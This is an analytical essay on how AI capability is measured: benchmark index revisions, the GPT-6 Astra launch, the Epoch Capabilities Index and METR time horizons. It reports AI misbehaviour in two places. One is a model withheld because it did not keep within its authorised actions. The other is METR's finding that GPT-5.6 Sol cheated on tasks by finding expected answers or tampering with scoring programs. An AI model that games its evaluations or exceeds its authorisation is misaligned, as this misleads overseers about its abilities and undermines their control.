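When it announced version 4.2 of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had delayed changes to keep the index stable during major launches, but that the frontier was moving too fast to wait. It removed GPQA Diamond, a science test on which all six models in OpenAI's table scored between 92.6% and 96.0%. Such close scores narrow the gaps between models' totals. The company also added two tests of office work and doubled the weight of private, held-out tests to 40%.

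These changes are reasonable. Astra's lead over Sol grew as held-out tests gained weight, which is evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI had tuned Astra to public benchmarks, but weak evidence, because Artificial Analysis changed several things at once. The lead was 0.3 points on 3 September and 6 points on 9 September, so someone could call Astra a minor or a major update depending on which figure they cited.

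Version 5 raised the held-out share to 60%. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Opus 5.5 led three of the version's nine tests, Astra led two, and four other models led one each. The revision also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined set of 1,000 questions. Astra scored 64% on the new set and Fable 5.1 scored 60%. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra in OpenAI's table, although the conditions may have differed.

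Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available, was the best model from an open-weight developer. It trailed the leader by 3 points in version 4.3 and by 12 in the new version 5. It had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%, but scored only 34% on a set of scientific research tasks where Astra scored 63%.

### What users could try

Most people could not use Astra on launch day. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that the first customers were companies with access to Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity platform. Subscribers to the most expensive personal plan complained that they couldn't use the model, and Altman apologised. Early opinions of GPT-5 had been based partly on the effects of a faulty router, but the early complaints about Astra were about access, so they are not evidence about its ability.

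Early praise came largely from companies that OpenAI quoted in its announcement. Independent commentators had to work from published numbers. Willison reported the 99.9% score that day but noted that it came from a special harness. He also gave the Standard score and the cost of both runs.

Paying subscribers got access to a restricted version over the following days. OpenAI had classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The public version helps with secure code review and patching but refuses more advanced requests, such as creating a working demonstration of a vulnerability. OpenAI had measured its published exploit scores without these safeguards, so users can't reproduce those scores, and a refusal doesn't show that the underlying model lacks the skill. OpenAI also warned that its safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, which could make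 the product seem less capable than the model.

Free Press Journal made another mismatched comparison, setting Astra's 100% on one exploit test against Sol's 5.5% on a different one. On the first test, ExploitBench, OpenAI reported 100% for Astra and 78.5% for Sol. Because both models might have seen those older vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second test from vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. These results suggest that Astra's lead does not come only from memorization, although OpenAI built and ran the test.

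Users also differ in how much computing they pay for. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on version 5 of its index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. Two people who have tried Opus 5.5 may therefore have seen very different performance.

Other restricted versions followed in the autumn. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, after the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Anthropic also limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations and sells Claude Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards, to all paying subscribers.

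### Models that stayed inside OpenAI

Some models are never released to the public. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said in late September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Its capabilities are unknown outside the company. OpenAI did release smaller models under the same version number, and someone who knew only GPT-6.1 Sol might have wrongly assumed it was the best model OpenAI had trained by then.

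*Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) presented 722 manuscripts written by another unreleased OpenAI model. The same model was behind OpenAI's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the manuscripts include a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for one class of objects.

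OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Even when there is a Lean proof, mathematicians have to confirm that its formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model, which they can't do with an unpublished benchmark run. But the manuscripts alone don't show how often the model fails, and outsiders can't test the model on their own problems. If most of the results are correct, OpenAI had a model in October that was considerably better at mathematics than the one its customers were using.

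### Astra after three months

OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent" model. Independent results never clearly supported this claim, since Astra trailed Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index at launch and then tied with it. By late October, Opus 5.5 was a point ahead of Astra, and GPT-6.1 Sol was two points behind Astra at a fifth of the cost per task. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 65, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

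Fable 5.2 beat Astra on a long software test, 69.9% to 65.5%, and on AutomationBench, 51.4% to 41.4%, according to Anthropic's own figures, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Gemini 4 Carbon beat both on AutomationBench with 53.9%.

ARC Prize's judgement that Astra was a noticeable step up has held up better. Eight weeks after its release, Astra came second on an index made mostly of held-out tests, though its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was close to the existing trend. Some users' choices also fit that judgement. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz recommended the new Claude model for difficult or very long tasks, where people would previously have considered Astra. For most other purposes, he expected no appreciable benefit over Opus 5.5. Later scores can't settle Brockman's claim about AGI without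 an agreed definition of the term.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than the September model on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost. But the new Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had left out nine on which a fallback model was used. Those nine tasks are 7% of the test, enough to change a 5.5-point lead noticeably.

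## Trends fitted to many releases: the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon

GPT-6.2 Astra's claimed lead over Claude Fable 5.2 came from a single test. Researchers can measure progress more reliably by combining many tests and fitting a trend to many releases. The two best-known measures of this kind are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on one scale according to their benchmark scores, and METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Both show rapid progress over two or three years, but leading models are now released only weeks apart, and the uncertainty in a score is usually larger than the gain from one to the next.

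### How the index joins benchmarks together

A benchmark only separates models whose ability is fairly close to its difficulty. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, while the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method that Epoch AI uses to compare models that never took the same tests. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, paid for the work. The method uses a formula like CAISI's, with a slope added:

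score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model 10 points above that difficulty scores 73%, and a model 20 points above it scores 88%. The first 10 points of capability add 23 percentage points to the score, and the next 10 add only 15 because the benchmark is closer to saturation.

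The researchers know only the scores, so they have to infer the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from them. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1 and the easier one has a difficulty of 130. A model that scores 73% on it must have a capability of 140. If the same model scores 27% on the harder benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty must be 150. A newer model that scores 50% on the harder benchmark then has a capability of 150, even if nobody ran it on the easier one.

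Real scores never fit this exactly. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are the least certain and probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

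The scores also don't determine the scale. Predicted scores would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by 10, or if they all doubled and the slopes halved. Two choices fix the scale, just as setting the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100 fixes the Celsius scale. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For its public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit in the paper is about 24 points on the index. The zero is arbitrary on both scales, so GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't mean it is 15% more capable.

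### One number for many abilities

A single number predicts most benchmark scores quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues found that the fitted values explained an average of 81% of the variation between models. The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, the Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that a second number captures much of what the first one misses. He called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

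This helps to explain why Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers considered a turning point, hardly stood out on the index. It scored 150.0 in Epoch AI's table, 3 points above Sonnet 4.5, level with GPT-5 and 3 points below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six days earlier. These scores would have been little help to someone choosing a model for programming.

The choice of benchmarks also determines how much weight each ability gets. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice in the fit without adding any questions. Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They suggest that users with other interests refit the statistical model with benchmarks they trust more, which would probably change the ranking of AI models with similar scores.

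### The size of one step

Since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI found that leading models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, improved by only 6 points a year. The newer trend is close to a straight line, but it consists of small and uneven steps. The table lists the models that led the index from GPT-5 onwards.

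| Model | Released | ECI | Gain over previous leader | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 148.9–152.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 156.1–161.2 |
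| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 159.3–165.8 |

Between o1-mini in September 2024 and Fable 5 in June 2026, a new model took the lead 12 times, on average every seven and a half weeks. The average gain was 2.2 points, while the leaders' intervals are about 3 to 6 points wide. o1 scored 6 points higher than o1-mini, and they are the only successive leaders whose intervals don't overlap. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), o1 also held the lead longer than any other model since GPT-4.

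On the invented benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a gain of 2 points would raise a score from 50% to 55%, or from 88% to 90%. By Wang's rule of thumb, a tester who ran both models once on the same 500 tasks would miss the first gain about four times in ten and the second about seven times in ten.

Two models can differ in ability even when their intervals overlap. If a 90% interval is 5 points wide, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.1. A real gain then has to be about 6 points to be detected 80% of the time, with false alarms in 5% of comparisons between equal models. At 14 points a year, a gain of that size takes about five months. This rough calculation assumes independent errors, but models that took the same tests share some of the error, so somewhat less time may be enough.

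The scores of old models also change, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. In an analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. In its September 2026 table, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead, by 153.3 to 153.1. The earlier analysis also included more old models, which may have contributed to the change.

### Where Astra falls

Epoch AI fitted its trend to data available on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so Astra's result could not influence the line. The trend value for the release date was 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8 for a new leading model. Astra scored 167, less than 2 points above the trend, or about six weeks ahead of schedule. This result does not support the idea that Astra broke with earlier progress, even though its 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 suggested a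 leap.

Nearly any plausible leading model would have been consistent with this forecast, because the prediction interval is almost 9 points wide. Even if progress had stopped completely and the next leader had scored no more than Astra's 167, it would have fallen below the interval only if it came out after about late January 2027, nearly five months after Astra. Until then, a reader of the index could not have distinguished the end of progress from an ordinary slow period.

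### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A trend over several years is easier to measure than a single step, and several analyses by Epoch AI staff suggest that the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index became steeper in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that had led the index between December 2021 and December 2025, without fixing in advance the date where the lines meet. The best fit rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speed-up is a factor of 1.3 to 3.1.

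Two lines always fit better than one, so Epoch AI also used criteria that penalise the extra flexibility. One of them gives a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the bend, meaning the data are 5.7 times as likely with a bend as without one. This result would raise an observer's belief in an acceleration from 50% to 85%. That is much stronger evidence than one launch can provide, but it still leaves the observer with a 15% chance that there was no acceleration.

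Ho and colleagues found nearly the same acceleration, a speed-up of 1.95 times in April 2024. This fell just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for detection. They also tested their method on simulated histories in which progress never accelerated, and it raised a false alarm in 38% of them. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would be only 1 / 0.38 = 2.6 times as likely when progress had accelerated as when it had not. In simulations with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two or three months. They recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

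The bend seems to come too early for reasoning models to have caused it. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and the 90% interval for the bend's date ends in August. The fitting method may explain this, because it requires the two lines to meet. If capability jumped in September, the line has to bend earlier to reach the higher level in time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later data. The best was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them. In the September 2026 data, the jump is nearly 5 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

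The same report looked for an acceleration in three other measures. It found one in METR's time horizon and in an index built from mathematics tests, but not in WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI gives two possible reasons. One is that WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models to work under these conditions. The other is that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

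A third possibility is that the tests changed along with the models. Many of the benchmarks released since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The formula gives each benchmark its own slope, which should correct for some of this, but only if all the benchmarks follow the same shape of curve. The case for a real acceleration is therefore good for mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results, but weak for work whose quality is hard to check.

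### How METR measures a time horizon

The ECI infers how hard a benchmark is from models' scores. METR measures difficulty by having skilled people do each task and recording how long they take. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the time people need for a task and β is the slope. The time horizon is h, because a model has a 50% chance of success when t = h. The formula is the same as the ECI's, with ln h as the model's capability and ln t as the task's difficulty.

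With a slope of 1, the formula simplifies to P = h / (h + t). A model with a time horizon of two hours would complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 73 seconds. The slope is invented, and a steeper curve would bring these task lengths closer together. But at any slope the model would fail half of two-hour tasks, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that someone can safely hand over two hours of work.

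Critics often object to the 50% bar for this reason. It does have a statistical advantage, since a tester needs far more tasks to tell 99% from 98% than to tell 50% from 40%. A few faulty tasks could also make 99% unreachable. If the slope stays the same from one model to the next, horizons at 50%, 80% and 99% differ in length but double at the same rate. But a developer who improves reliability on short tasks more than success on long ones would change the slope, and the 50% horizon would then miss much of the gain to users.

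The estimates are very uncertain for strong models. Epoch AI's copy of METR's results, from an older version of the task set, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The upper end is 11 times the lower end, which is three and a half doublings, or 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The interval also includes GPT-5's estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes, so METR's data were not strong enough to show with confidence that Opus 4.5 was better than a model released three and a half months earlier.

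A model's horizon is easiest to estimate when the model solves some long tasks and fails others. Once it solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve extends beyond the data, and the point where it crosses 50% depends on a few results. The website Globaia reports that the longest horizon had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026, and that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

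### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The three figures differ because, for each one, METR used a different rule for scoring attempts in which Sol had cheated. Cheating here means getting a task marked as solved without doing the intended work, for example by finding the expected answer or tampering with the scoring program.

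When a model cheats on a task, a tester can count the attempt as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success, and the estimated horizon rises in that order. Suppose a model honestly solves 40% of 16-hour tasks, cheats on 40% and fails the remaining 20%. With a slope of 1, the horizon is h = t × P / (1 − P), where t is the task length and P is the success rate. The horizon is then about 11 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures, 32 hours if they are left out and 64 hours if they count as successes.

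| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 40% | about 11 hours |
| Left out | 67% | 32 hours |
| Counts as success | 80% | 64 hours |

These numbers are invented, and a flatter curve would spread the three horizons further apart. In METR's real results, the highest figure was at least 24 times the lowest. If the horizon doubles every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

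METR did not regard these figures as robust. The lowest figure seems the safest basis for claims about what Sol had shown it could do, since cheating on a task doesn't demonstrate the skill it was meant to test. But that figure may underestimate Sol's capability, because Sol might have been able to complete those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get past the scoring, which matters for safety but is weak evidence of whether it could do a week of useful work.

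### Points and hours

Hours seem a more natural unit than points on an index. Yet the two measures describe nearly the same progress in different units. Ho and colleagues compared them for models that had both scores and found that, in minutes,

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

The formula gives a horizon of about three hours for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65 on their scale. METR's estimate is 2 hours 17 minutes. On models not used to fit it, the formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The typical single benchmark explained 62%, and SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons worse than guessing the average.

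Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. By the formula, this steady gain corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by 7.6 each year. The same models' progress therefore appears as a straight line on a graph of the ECI and as a curve that keeps getting steeper on a graph of time horizons. We can't tell from either graph whether AI progress is really steady or explosive.

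Measuring progress by the minutes added to a model's time horizon leads to strange conclusions. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, the estimated horizon rose from 114 to 289 minutes. That gain of 175 minutes is larger than Opus 4.1's whole horizon, so by this measure AI progressed more in the three and a half months between the two models than in its entire previous history. The same gain is 1.3 doublings, or between 5 and 6 points on the ECI, which is fast but unremarkable. The length of the horizon also depends on who is timed doing the tasks, because people who know a codebase well can finish a task in a fraction of the time that equally skilled newcomers need.

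The size of an ECI point depends on the logistic curve used in the fit. Another S-shaped curve might fit about as well, but the steps from 140 to 150 and from 150 to 160 might no longer be equal. The order of models would barely change, and neither would the dates on which closed and open-weight models reached the same level, so the lag between them in months would stay about the same. A claim that progress has accelerated is more sensitive to the choice of curve because it assumes that equal steps in score represent equal gains in capability. A different curve could make the trend in scores over time straighter or more curved.

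### Tuning and shared blind spots

Developers can raise a model's score on the index by tuning for its benchmarks, but tuning for only one has a limited effect. Suppose a model at 150 takes ten benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. If tuning lifts one of its scores from 50% to 73%, its estimated capability rises by only about 1 point. That matters little in a trend of 14 points a year, but it is almost half of a typical new leader's gain. If tuning lifts all ten scores by that much, the estimate rises by 10 points, because averaging across benchmarks no longer dilutes the effect.

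Combining tests also doesn't remove a bias they share. Both the ECI and the time horizon rely on tasks with clear instructions and scorable results, and developers use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning. The close agreement between the two measures is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated measures would be. METR found that project maintainers rejected many edits that had passed the automatic tests, which suggests that some of the measured progress doesn't carry over to ordinary work.

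Epoch AI takes many scores from outside testers, who often run different models in different harnesses. These differences can add several points of noise to one model's score. They should mostly cancel out across dozens of models, unless harnesses improve over time. If they do, the trend measures the combined progress of models and harnesses, which may be what users want to know, but it overstates how much the models themselves have improved.

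### The trend at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's trend, extrapolated from models released up to June, gives an Epoch Capabilities Index score of 169.4 for 17 December 2026, with a prediction interval from 165.7 to 175.7. The interval is 10 points wide, equivalent to more than eight months of progress, so a December release could look like a breakthrough or a disappointment and still be consistent with the trend.

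According to Globaia, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The benchmark trend in the assessment uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR's figure is higher than the one Anthropic published with its model Haiku 5.5, mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

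Both figures could be correct for the models they cover. People who can only see public releases may notice an acceleration months late, or mistake delayed releases for a slowdown. They also can't check the higher estimate, since they have no access to the models behind it. METR concluded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.
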